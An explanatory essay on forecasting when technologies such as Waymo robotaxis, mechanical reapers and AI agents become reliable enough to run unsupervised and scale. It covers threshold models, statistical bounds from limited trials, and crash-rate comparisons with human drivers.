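# Forecasting when a technology becomes reliable enough to scale rapidly: robotaxis, earlier machines and AI agents

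## Why a working technology can stay in trials for years

Some technologies work in demonstrations for years, stay in small trials, and then spread fast once they fail rarely enough to run without a person watching. Lifts once had attendants, and telephone exchanges had operators. The best-documented recent case is the robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, took roughly 15 years to drive its first 100 million miles without a human driver and about seven months to drive the next 100 million, according to *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*, Antoine Buteau's digest of talks by the company's co-chief executive. Investors, regulators and taxi drivers would all like to predict when such a change will happen. The same question now applies to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, where the person watching is whoever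 reviews the program's work.

### The basic terms

Reliability means how rarely a system fails at its task under stated conditions. It can be expressed as a success rate (a car completes 99% of its trips without a failure) or as the average distance a car covers between failures. Both measures require a decision about what counts as a failure. It could be a crash that injures a passenger, or a stall that leaves the car in a junction until staff fetch it. A fleet can have very few of these crashes and still stall often.

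Exposure is the amount of use over which we count failures. For robotaxis it is usually measured in miles, and Waymo (2026) put its total at 270 million autonomous miles that September. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, so a car that fails five times in 10,000 miles has a rate of one per 2,000 miles. The inverse, 2,000 miles, is the mean exposure between failures.

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts failures tenfold, for example from one failed trip in a hundred to one in a thousand. The count depends on the unit. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that the fleet was covering over 4 million miles and about half a million rides a week, or some eight miles per ride. If such a fleet failed once every 1,000 miles, it would have three nines by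 the mile but only about two by the ride (99.2%).

Supervision means that a person watches or reviews the system and can stop or correct a failure before it does harm. In a test car, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Remote assistance differs from supervision because nobody has to watch the car the whole time. The car has no driver aboard, and staff at a distance help when it requests help.

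The operating domain is the set of places, conditions or task types in which a system may run, such as suburban streets in dry weather. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that Waymo plans mainly by domain (freeways, cold, fog, traffic density) and then checks whether a given city falls inside it. A system's reliability in one domain is weak evidence of its reliability in another.

The reliability threshold is how reliable a system must be before a given user, operator or regulator will let it run without constant human supervision. Waymo holds a formal safety review, with published acceptance criteria, before its system goes onto public roads. The pass mark in that review is the company's own threshold. A state regulator or a nervous passenger may have a stricter one.

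### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration shows that a system can succeed once, usually on a route and day its makers chose, but a service must also handle rare cases that appear only over millions of repetitions. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−n/m), where *m* is the mean number of miles between failures. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles on average will therefore complete a 100-mile route without failure about 90% of the time, and its makers can repeat a failed run. A car that fails once every million miles will complete the same route 99.99% of the time, so a person watching a single run of either car will probably see no failures. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, however, the first system would fail about 4,000 times a week and the second about four times.

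About a dozen people started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, including several veterans of a 2007 robot-car contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held in a mock city. They set out to drive 100,000 autonomous miles and to complete ten 100-mile routes with no human intervention. According to Antoine Buteau, Dolgov recalled that they met both goals in roughly 18 months. The project took about another decade to offer a paid service without drivers.

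Dolgov returned to this gap in the summer of 2026, in a talk at Startup School, an event for founders run by the investment firm Y Combinator. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of the talk, puts a working demonstration at "at best 1% of the work", but elsewhere calls the same early milestones the first 90%. The two figures are compatible if 90% describes performance and 1% describes effort. Electrek (2026) reported from the talk that 90% or 99% is the easy part and that each additional nine takes roughly ten times more effort. If the first nine takes one unit of work, the second ten and the third a hundred, then the first is one part in 111 of the work on a product with three nines (99.9%), or a little under 1%, and an even smaller share for anything more reliable. On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov called the tenfold figure a "standard engineering rule of thumb". It was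 not derived from data, and if each nine took the same effort, the demonstration would be a far larger share of the work.

The later nines of reliability call for a different kind of work. Waymo's researchers took a general model trained on images and text and retrained it to produce a driving path instead of sentences. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that such a system drives "pretty darn well" in the normal case but is still orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. To close the gap, the company built a simulator in which other road users react to the car, so that it can practise rare events, and a separate model, the critic, that grades the driving. The car also needs extra hardware that would make no visible difference in clear weather with clean sensors. In the talk, Electrek reported, Dolgov said that one leaf on a sensor can bring a robot to a full stop. He then showed a Waymo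 that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not shift and drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors.

Such rare events become routine when a fleet drives enough miles. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described "one in a million" events as weekly occurrences for its fleet. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) argued that a system that works 99% of the time might look impressive in a demonstration but would cause hundreds if not thousands of crashes at scale. That is plausible as an order of magnitude. At half a million rides a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 5,000 failed rides, although most would presumably not involve a crash.

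Progress in AI has made demonstrations a weaker sign that a product is close. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), Dolgov said that the latest models could give a team a great demonstration almost out of the box, but that the really hard problems were in the remaining 0.0001%. If each new technique brings the first demonstration forward by years and the finished service by much less, the wait between them gets longer, and a forecaster who applies an old rule such as "five years from demonstration to product" will predict the product too early.

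This argument comes from Waymo, which has a long head start and benefits if everyone believes there is no quick way to catch up. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* noted this in August 2026 and added that rapid advances in AI could still prove there is a faster path. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on one, with single neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. But people outside Waymo describe a similar gap. On the podcast Latent Space, the founders of Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, talked about "the brittle last 1%" in robotics. One of them said that after nearly a decade they can look at a robotics demonstration and predict the next 20 problems the company behind it will hit. If that is right, the gap is at least partly predictable. Even if Waymo's rivals find a much easier way to reach the later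 nines of reliability, someone will still have to count failures over a great many miles to confirm it.

### Why gradual improvement can lead to sudden growth

As long as every car needs a safety driver, adding cars means adding staff. The operator pays for the sensors and computers and saves nothing on wages, so it has little commercial reason to run more cars than it needs for testing. Making the car ten times more reliable does not change this if it is still not reliable enough to run without a safety driver. The driver steps in less often but still has to be in the car.

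Suppose a car averages 1,000 miles between failures, must reach one million before it can run without a safety driver, and doubles its reliability every year. It needs ten doublings, so it crosses the threshold after about ten years. After nine years it averages 512,000 miles between failures, but there is still a person in every driver's seat. Someone who tracks only the size of the fleet would see almost no change for a decade, even though reliability doubled every year.

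Once cars can run without a supervisor, growth depends on capital to buy vehicles, permits to run them and people who want rides. These can expand much faster than a workforce with one driver per car. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that Waymo can in some cases go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state lacks rules on robotaxis. In those places, a car that meets its maker's threshold may still have to wait for regulators.

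Real transitions are less sharp than the invented one. A driverless fleet still employs people. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that Waymo's cars return to the depot, where staff clean them and plug in the charging cables by hand. But the fleet needs fewer people per car, because one cleaner can look after many cars and a safety driver only one. Operators also cross the threshold in one operating domain at a time. Waymo began its commercial service in Chandler, Arizona, which Dolgov rated as low to medium in complexity, and expanded to denser streets and freeways later. Total growth therefore combines several jumps at different dates and looks smoother than any one of them.

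Companies can also sell many supervised systems without coming near the threshold. Driver-assistance features, which steer and brake while the owner keeps watch, need far fewer nines of reliability because the owner can correct their mistakes. Waymo calls the idea of improving such a system until it can drive alone a "false summit", arguing that driving without a human reveals situations that a supervisor might smooth over without noticing. Tesla's strategy rests on the opposite view, and Dolgov conceded on Cheeky Pint that the jump to driving alone is possible, though a "qualitative" one. On either view, failure counts from supervised driving reflect the car and the human together, so they can make the car look more reliable than it would be alone.

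### Three dates that forecasts confuse

The forecast "Self-driving cars will arrive by 2020" is too ambiguous to check because it could refer to any of three events. In Waymo's case, those events are far apart in time.

| Date | What has to happen | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | The system completes the task, with a person ready to step in | About 2010, when the Google team met its two tests |
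| First unsupervised operation | The system runs without supervision in some operating domain | A single driverless ride in Austin on 20 October 2015; a commercial service in Chandler in 2020 |
| Start of rapid growth | Deployment multiplies within a year or so | By 2025, when the number of trips quadrupled |

Someone who made that prediction in 2015 was ten years too cautious about the demonstration, right about unsupervised operation (if the Chandler service is the test) and about five years too early for rapid growth. The middle row also shows how much the answer depends on wording. The Austin ride was on a public road with no driver, but it was only one ride. For most purposes a forecaster should require regular operation, because a single trip without a supervisor has the same weakness as any other demonstration.

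People tend to overlook the wait between unsupervised operation and rapid growth. Dolgov said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that about eight years passed between Waymo's first rides with no human driver aboard and its serving the public in four cities. In early 2026 it opened four more in one day. During those eight years, the company replaced the system it had used in Chandler with one built around larger AI models, collected data all over the United States, and aimed for the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix. It had first become reliable enough to drive unsupervised in a domain too small and too easy to support much growth, and had to reach that reliability again in a larger one.

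### The five steps of a forecast

To estimate these dates, a forecaster first sets the threshold by specifying how rarely the system must fail, at what, in which operating domain and in whose judgement. The forecaster then measures current reliability from trial data and projects when it will reach the threshold. Next, the forecaster looks for signals, which are observable events that tend to come before rapid growth and can change the projected date. Finally, the forecaster estimates how fast deployment will grow after the system reaches the threshold, given the available capital, permits and demand.

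## Setting the threshold: how reliable is reliable enough

An operator deciding whether to remove a safety driver can start by comparing the driver's pay with the cost of the harm the driver prevents. The pay per mile stays the same as the car improves, but the driver prevents less harm, so the pay eventually exceeds the cost of that harm.

### The cost threshold

Let *s* be the cost of supervision per unit of use (here, a mile) and *L* the cost of the harm from one failure. Let *p* be the failure rate without supervision and *q* the failure rate with it. An unsupervised mile then has an expected cost of *pL*, and a supervised mile costs *s* + *qL*. Removing the supervisor pays when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

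(*p* − *q*)*L* < *s*

The left side is the harm that the supervisor prevents per mile, and the right side is what the supervisor costs.

Suppose a safety driver earns $25 an hour and the car averages 12 miles an hour, so supervision costs about $2.08 a mile. If each failure costs $100,000 and the driver would prevent every failure, so that *q* is zero, the operator saves money by removing the driver once *p* falls below 2.08 / 100,000, or about one failure per 48,000 miles.

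These inputs are illustrative, and the least certain of them, *L*, matters most. The threshold rises in proportion to it. If a failure costs $1,000, one failure every 480 miles is good enough, but if it costs $10 million, the car must go 4.8 million miles between failures. Doubling the driver's wage halves the threshold to 24,000 miles. Doubling the car's average speed raises it to 96,000, because the driver then covers twice as many miles for the same pay. A driver who would catch only half of the failures is worth half as much, which also lowers the threshold to 24,000 miles.

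Real fleets fail in several ways, and the operator has to add up the harm from all of them. If the same car also stalls once every 1,000 miles, and each stall costs $500 to clear, stalls use up 50 cents of the $2.08 a mile. That leaves $1.58 a mile for crashes, so the car must now average about 63,000 miles between them. The operator should also subtract from *s* what it will spend on remote assistance after removing the driver.

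### When safety is the stricter bar

A car can pass the cost threshold and still be much more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. Waymo estimates from police reports that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas it serves, or about one per 265,000 miles. If every failure in the worked example were an injury crash, a car that only just met the cost threshold would have about 21 per million miles, 5.5 times the human rate. The operator would profit from removing the driver, but a regulator who wanted the car to be at least as safe as a person would not allow it. In this example the safety threshold is stricter than the cost threshold, so a forecast based on cost alone would predict rapid scaling too early.

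The two thresholds are equal when an injury crash costs the operator about $550,000. Above that figure, the operator's own losses would justify a stricter standard than the human benchmark. However, *L* includes only the harm the operator pays for. If injured people go uncompensated, or a stalled car delays an ambulance and the company doesn't pay for the delay, the cost threshold will be too lax for society.

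The human benchmark also varies with the operating domain. In Waymo's data, it ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix (one per 513,000 miles) to 6.71 in San Francisco (one per 149,000). A car that had an injury crash every 300,000 miles in both cities would be about twice as safe as human drivers in San Francisco but considerably more dangerous than human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo's own fleet averaged 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, or about one per 1.5 million miles, and had a lower rate than the local benchmark in all five areas for which the company gives figures.

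### The same rule for AI agents

A similar rule exists for software. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, compare an AI agent with a chat tool, which leaves the user to act on its answers. In their model, the user should prefer the agent when

*R*(agent) ≥ *R*(chat) + *K*/*C*

Here each *R* is a success rate and *C* is the average cost of a failure. *K* is the extra cost per task of using the agent, counting time (including oversight), interruptions and switching between programs.

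If *K* is positive, the required success rate falls as failures become more expensive. When the cost of a failure varies between tasks, the agent is the better choice on every task where that cost is at least *K* divided by the agent's lead in reliability. Alpay and Alpay conclude that a "heavy right tail", meaning a minority of tasks with very costly failures, favours earlier use of agents.

This looks like the reverse of the robotaxi case, in which costlier failures require greater reliability. The difference is the sign of *K*. Alpay and Alpay's result applies to an agent that is more reliable than the chat tool but more trouble to use, and high stakes justify the extra trouble. A car without a safety driver is cheaper to run but fails more often, so *K* is negative. Replacing *K* with −*s* turns their formula into the cost threshold above. *K* is usually negative for an agent that works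 without human review too, since its main attraction is saving the reviewer's time. The sign also determines which way to err when the cost of failure is uncertain. Alpay and Alpay's cautious version of the rule uses a low estimate of that cost, but an operator about to remove a supervisor should use a high one.

Alpay and Alpay illustrate the formula with a simulation of 200 invented tasks. The chat tool succeeds about 60% of the time and the agent about 80%, *K* is 0.4, and the average loss from a failure is 1.0. The threshold is therefore 0.6 + 0.4/1.0, or 100%. The agent's 20-point lead would justify the extra trouble only on tasks where a failure causes a loss of at least 2.0, and no task in the simulation exceeds 1.5. The simulation doesn't measure real agents, but it shows that an agent can be more reliable than the alternative and still not be worth using.

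### Why shared thresholds make growth sudden

Each user has a threshold for adopting a technology, and the spread of those thresholds determines whether growth is sudden or gradual. Economists worked this out for farm machinery long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

The mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cuts grain, also took decades to spread. Cyrus McCormick demonstrated one in 1831, and a rival, Obed Hussey, patented another in 1833. The McCormick family sold two machines in 1840, 29 in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859 (Rhodes, 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). The traditional explanation for the surge in the mid-1850s is that the Crimean War pushed up wheat prices. In the 1960s the economist Paul David offered another explanation, based on wages and farm size. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, but the wages it saved depended on how much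 grain there was to cut, so it paid only above a certain acreage. Railway building drove up wages in the Midwest, which lowered that acreage, and farms were also getting bigger, so more of them passed the threshold each year.

David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, gives the general form of the model. Let *z* be the characteristic that matters (for the reaper, acreage), *z*\* the threshold, and *F*(*z*\*) the share of farms below it. The share that should adopt is

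*D* = 1 − *F*(*z*\*)

If the threshold falls at a steady percentage rate *λ*, and the logarithms of farm sizes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, *D* follows the S-shaped curve often seen in studies of new technology. The curve's steepness is *γλ*, where *γ* is larger when farm sizes are more tightly clustered. Adoption takes about 4.4/(*γλ*) years to go from 10% to 90%. Growth can be fast because the technology is improving quickly or because the users are alike, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the curve alone. David notes that identical firms would all choose to adopt on the same date, and only the supply of machines would limit how fast they did.

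The same reasoning applies to reliability. Suppose the average number of miles a system travels between failures doubles every year. If nearly all users require between 40,000 and 60,000 miles, the system goes from satisfying the first of them to satisfying the last in about seven months. If their requirements range from 5,000 to 5 million miles, this takes about ten years. Someone who saw only the number of users would think the system had made a breakthrough in the first case, although its reliability improved at the same rate in both.

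Robotaxi growth comes in jumps because a few companies and regulators decide when cars can run without a driver, and each decision covers a whole fleet or a whole state. AI agents will probably spread more gradually, other things equal, because the harm from a failure varies from an awkward email to a deleted customer database, and each firm can decide separately for each task. Firms could still hand over a group of tasks quickly if failures in those tasks would do similar harm.

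In *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, Pomfret (1976) added the actual distribution of farm sizes to the threshold model and reproduced the S-shaped spread of reapers in Ontario between 1850 and 1870. But improvements in the machine explained more of that spread than farm size or wages did. This supports an earlier criticism of David's original study by the economist Alan Olmstead. According to Rhodes, Olmstead faulted David for treating the reaper as fully developed from the start, even though the machines of the 1830s were crude and unreliable. (David's 2003 account does include a better design, which McCormick patented in 1845, among the causes.) So the reaper was slow to spread partly because early machines were unreliable.

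Olmstead's other objection is that farmers shared reapers. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found that a surprisingly large number of the early buyers were small farmers, and that local markets and cooperative arrangements let one machine serve several farms. A farm below David's threshold could therefore use a reaper years before his model predicted. Similarly, if a supplier agrees to pay for failures, the buyer's *L* falls and the buyer can accept a less reliable system. A forecaster who calculates each user's threshold separately will miss such arrangements.

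Users may also hold back after a system has passed their threshold if fast progress is lowering its price. In a later version of David's model, a buyer compares the profit lost by waiting with the interest saved and the expected fall in price. With interest at 8%, a machine that costs $100,000 and never wears out is worth buying once it brings in $8,000 a year. If its price is also falling by $10,000 a year, the buyer should wait until it would bring in $18,000. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, Hall (2004) adds that uncertainty has a similar effect, because a buyer who cannot recover the cost of adopting gains by waiting to learn more.

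Hall also describes a rival explanation of the S-curve, in which users may all be alike but learn about the technology from one another at different times. If that is the main cause of delay, measurements of reliability will not predict growth. This could well describe passengers, who may try a robotaxi after a friend has, but it is a poor explanation of the decision to remove the safety driver, because the operator knows its own failure rate better than anyone.

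### The dispute over the safety bar

People disagree about whether a machine that is only as safe as a human is safe enough. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the best-known case for a low threshold in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled road deaths under a policy that allows automated vehicles onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and compared it with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

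RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The public then adopts them faster, but they don't reach 80% of miles until 2070, and they save 580,000 lives.

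Kalra and Groves argue for a low bar because cars improve by driving and because people take decades to replace their vehicles. The second reason seems to matter more in these scenarios. Early sales bring near-perfect cars forward by only about five years, from 2040 to 2035, but they give adoption a 20-year head start. The case for a low bar is therefore weaker for a technology that can spread within a few years of approval, as software can.

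The first part has also proved less demanding than it looked in 2017. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 271 million rider-only miles, which it drove with its own fleet, without selling cars to the public. But those miles were a large deployment on public roads, and a strict bar would be hard to enforce without one. RAND's news release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), cites earlier research which found that proving a car's safety by test driving alone would take decades or longer.

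The main objection to a low bar is that the public may not accept it. Kalra conceded that a backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", even if the car was relatively safe, and that the right bar was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the research.) The cost threshold can account for such a backlash. If each injury crash carries a 1% chance of a suspension that would cost the operator $500 million, this adds $5 million to *L*. In the worked example, the threshold then rises from one failure per 48,000 miles to one per 2.4 million, far beyond the human benchmark. A suspension costs more when the fleet is larger, so an operator may become more cautious as it grows. *L* also rises if juries award more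 against a company than against an ordinary driver.

Waymo has kept expanding even though some people think robotaxis must be perfect. In October 2025, after a Waymo allegedly ran over a well-known San Francisco cat called KitKat, a Semafor columnist argued that being astonishingly good compared with humans was "not even remotely good enough", and that a single death could shut the company down. Others called for the cars to be taken off the road. Despite the outrage, Waymo opened in four more cities in one day a few months later.

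Surveys suggest that people want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* by presenting 499 people with different levels of traffic risk and recording how many accepted each one. Liu told Security Technology's *Risks of the New Ride* that the result was a surprise, since some regulators had suggested that twice as safe might be enough. Liu, Wang and Vincent found the same demand in China and South Korea in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*. People accepted less risk from a self-driving vehicle than from a human-driven one described as equally safe, because they trusted it less. If low trust is the reason, the demand could soften as people gain experience of the cars.

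The table converts these standards into miles per injury crash, using the overall human benchmark. The conversion is rough because Kalra and Groves modelled deaths and the surveys covered traffic risk more broadly.

| Standard | Compared with the human rate | Miles per injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold, if a failure costs $100,000 | 5.5 times as many crashes | 48,000 |
| Human benchmark | Equal | 265,000 |
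| 10% safer | 10% fewer | 295,000 |
| Twice as safe | 50% fewer | 530,000 |
| Four to five times as safe | 75–80% fewer | 1.06–1.33 million |
| Waymo's record to June 2026 | 82% fewer | 1.49 million |
| 90% safer | 90% fewer | 2.65 million |

Four times as safe is the same as 75% safer, so the survey respondents were asking for roughly the policy that Kalra and Groves argued against. Waymo's fleet as a whole meets that demand, but by the company's own figures it is only about 3.5 times as safe as human drivers in Phoenix and 2.9 times in Los Angeles. An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which used a different measure, found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or about 3.2 times as safe, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Yet people in Phoenix and Los Angeles ride in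 Waymos every day. Individual thresholds vary around the survey average, and a service can start with the passengers who require the least safety, whereas a regulator's threshold applies to every car in its territory.

Insurers may set their own threshold. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. Until then, operators may not get lower premiums for safer cars, which would give them less financial incentive to exceed the regulator's minimum.

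If reliability grows exponentially, these disagreements matter less for a forecast than their size suggests. Raising the threshold from 10% safer to four times as safe requires a little under two more doublings of the distance between crashes, and raising it from 10% to 90% safer requires just over three. Choosing the wrong threshold therefore puts the forecast off by two or three years if reliability doubles every year, and by five to ten years if it doubles every three years.

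## Measuring reliability from a limited trial

After setting a threshold, a forecaster has to find out how far the system is from it. The usual evidence is a trial in which the worst failures have happened rarely or not at all. A fleet that has driven for a year without killing anyone may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough for a death to be likely.

### What a clean record proves

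The simplest way to tell these apart is the Poisson model, which assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate *λ*. Over *n* units of exposure, the chance of exactly *k* failures is

*P*(*k*) = (*λn*)^*k* e^(−*λn*) / *k*!

With no failures this reduces to e^(−*λn*), the formula used earlier for a faultless demonstration. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%. Then *λn* is ln 20, or about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

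*λ* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a car drives 30,000 miles without a crash, we can say with 95% confidence that it crashes no more than once every 10,000 miles on average. Here, 95% confidence means only that a car with a higher crash rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

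That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate precisely, and how far a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers must drive to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
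| To show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show that a car 20% safer is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row depends heavily on how much safer the car is than human drivers, and a smaller advantage takes more miles to prove. If the car's rate of injuries or deaths is a fraction *A* below the human rate *H*, the miles needed are proportional to (1 − *A*)/(*A*²*H*). A car that causes half as many injuries as human drivers do needs about a tenth of the 161 million miles. A car that is 10% safer, the standard that Kalra and Groves favoured, would need about 51 billion miles to prove it from death rates.

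In the first calculation, one death raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.74/*n* and the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million. A second death raises the required distance to 578 million miles.

### Adding evidence from before the trial

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it went onto the road. Bayesian methods include that knowledge by starting with a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior) and updating it as the miles accumulate. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of a prior.

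*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) offers a cautious way around this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

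If there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior assumes that the car is either exactly 100 times safer or very slightly worse than a human. Let *θ* be the assessor's initial confidence, *p* the human death rate and *ε* the target rate, a hundredth of *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human are

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90%, or 9 to 1, must raise the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, must raise them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Prior evidence can therefore cut RAND's figure by three quarters, but a sceptic who uses this method needs more miles than RAND calculated.

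One death raises the required mileage far more here than in the rule of three. The assessor's statement allows for an almost perfect car, and Zhao and colleagues allow rates as low as one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is very strong evidence against it. After one death, the least favourable prior therefore puts the assessor's 90% at that lowest rate. Solving the model for one death gives about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The increase comes partly from the extreme lower limit. With a limit of one death per 10¹² miles, the requirement is about 0.9 billion.

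The method also requires a good reason for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from backup systems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They concede that nobody has yet found a way to justify priors strong enough for the safety now expected of self-driving cars.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver aboard in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo states, as both a number and a percentage, how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from those two figures. The intervals come from applying Waymo's method, an exact Poisson calculation, to those counts.

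| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

The rate of serious crashes is based on three events, so the top of its uncertainty interval is about 14 times the bottom. But even the top is about 85% below the human benchmark, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

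Chance can sometimes explain the absence of serious crashes in a single city. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it had none. In Los Angeles, it drove 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well below the local human benchmark of 0.15. Austin's 21.1 million miles give a bound of 0.14, only slightly below the benchmark of 0.17. Atlanta's 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could plausibly have had no serious crashes there either.

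These figures pool every version of the car since 2020, although the Poisson model assumes a constant failure rate. Waymo pools the versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Because the fleet has grown, recent miles make up most of the total. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the latest software change could break the earlier trend and even raise the failure rate sharply, and that past data would not show this.

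### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts from police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. Several other choices also affect the result.

The largest correction is for unreported crashes. US government researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, whereas Waymo must report every alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. Waymo therefore raises the human rate of injury crashes to include unreported ones. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The 32% is a national estimate and may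 not fit each city. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the estimate doesn't affect those comparisons.

Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, because dense districts generally have more crashes per mile than quiet ones and passengers choose a taxi's destinations. The company weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

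The comparison ignores fault on both sides. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo from behind while it was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces the company's federal report. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, and the crash counts against Waymo. Ignoring fault avoids disputes over blame, but it also means that even a perfect driver would have a crash rate above zero.

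Comparing a fleet's crash rate with the national rate also requires counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower rate would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

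### The IIHS and Swiss Re studies

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the institute's own comparison, built from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, such as crashes off public roads or with the automation switched off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes across several companies, only 22% met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes that met it, over about 50 million miles.

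Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities and years (the threefold gap mentioned earlier) and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, which gives a Poisson interval of about 60% to 76%, not counting any error in the researchers' judgements. The comparison counts Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report. People often don't report crashes they should, so this probably makes Waymo's cars look worse than they are.

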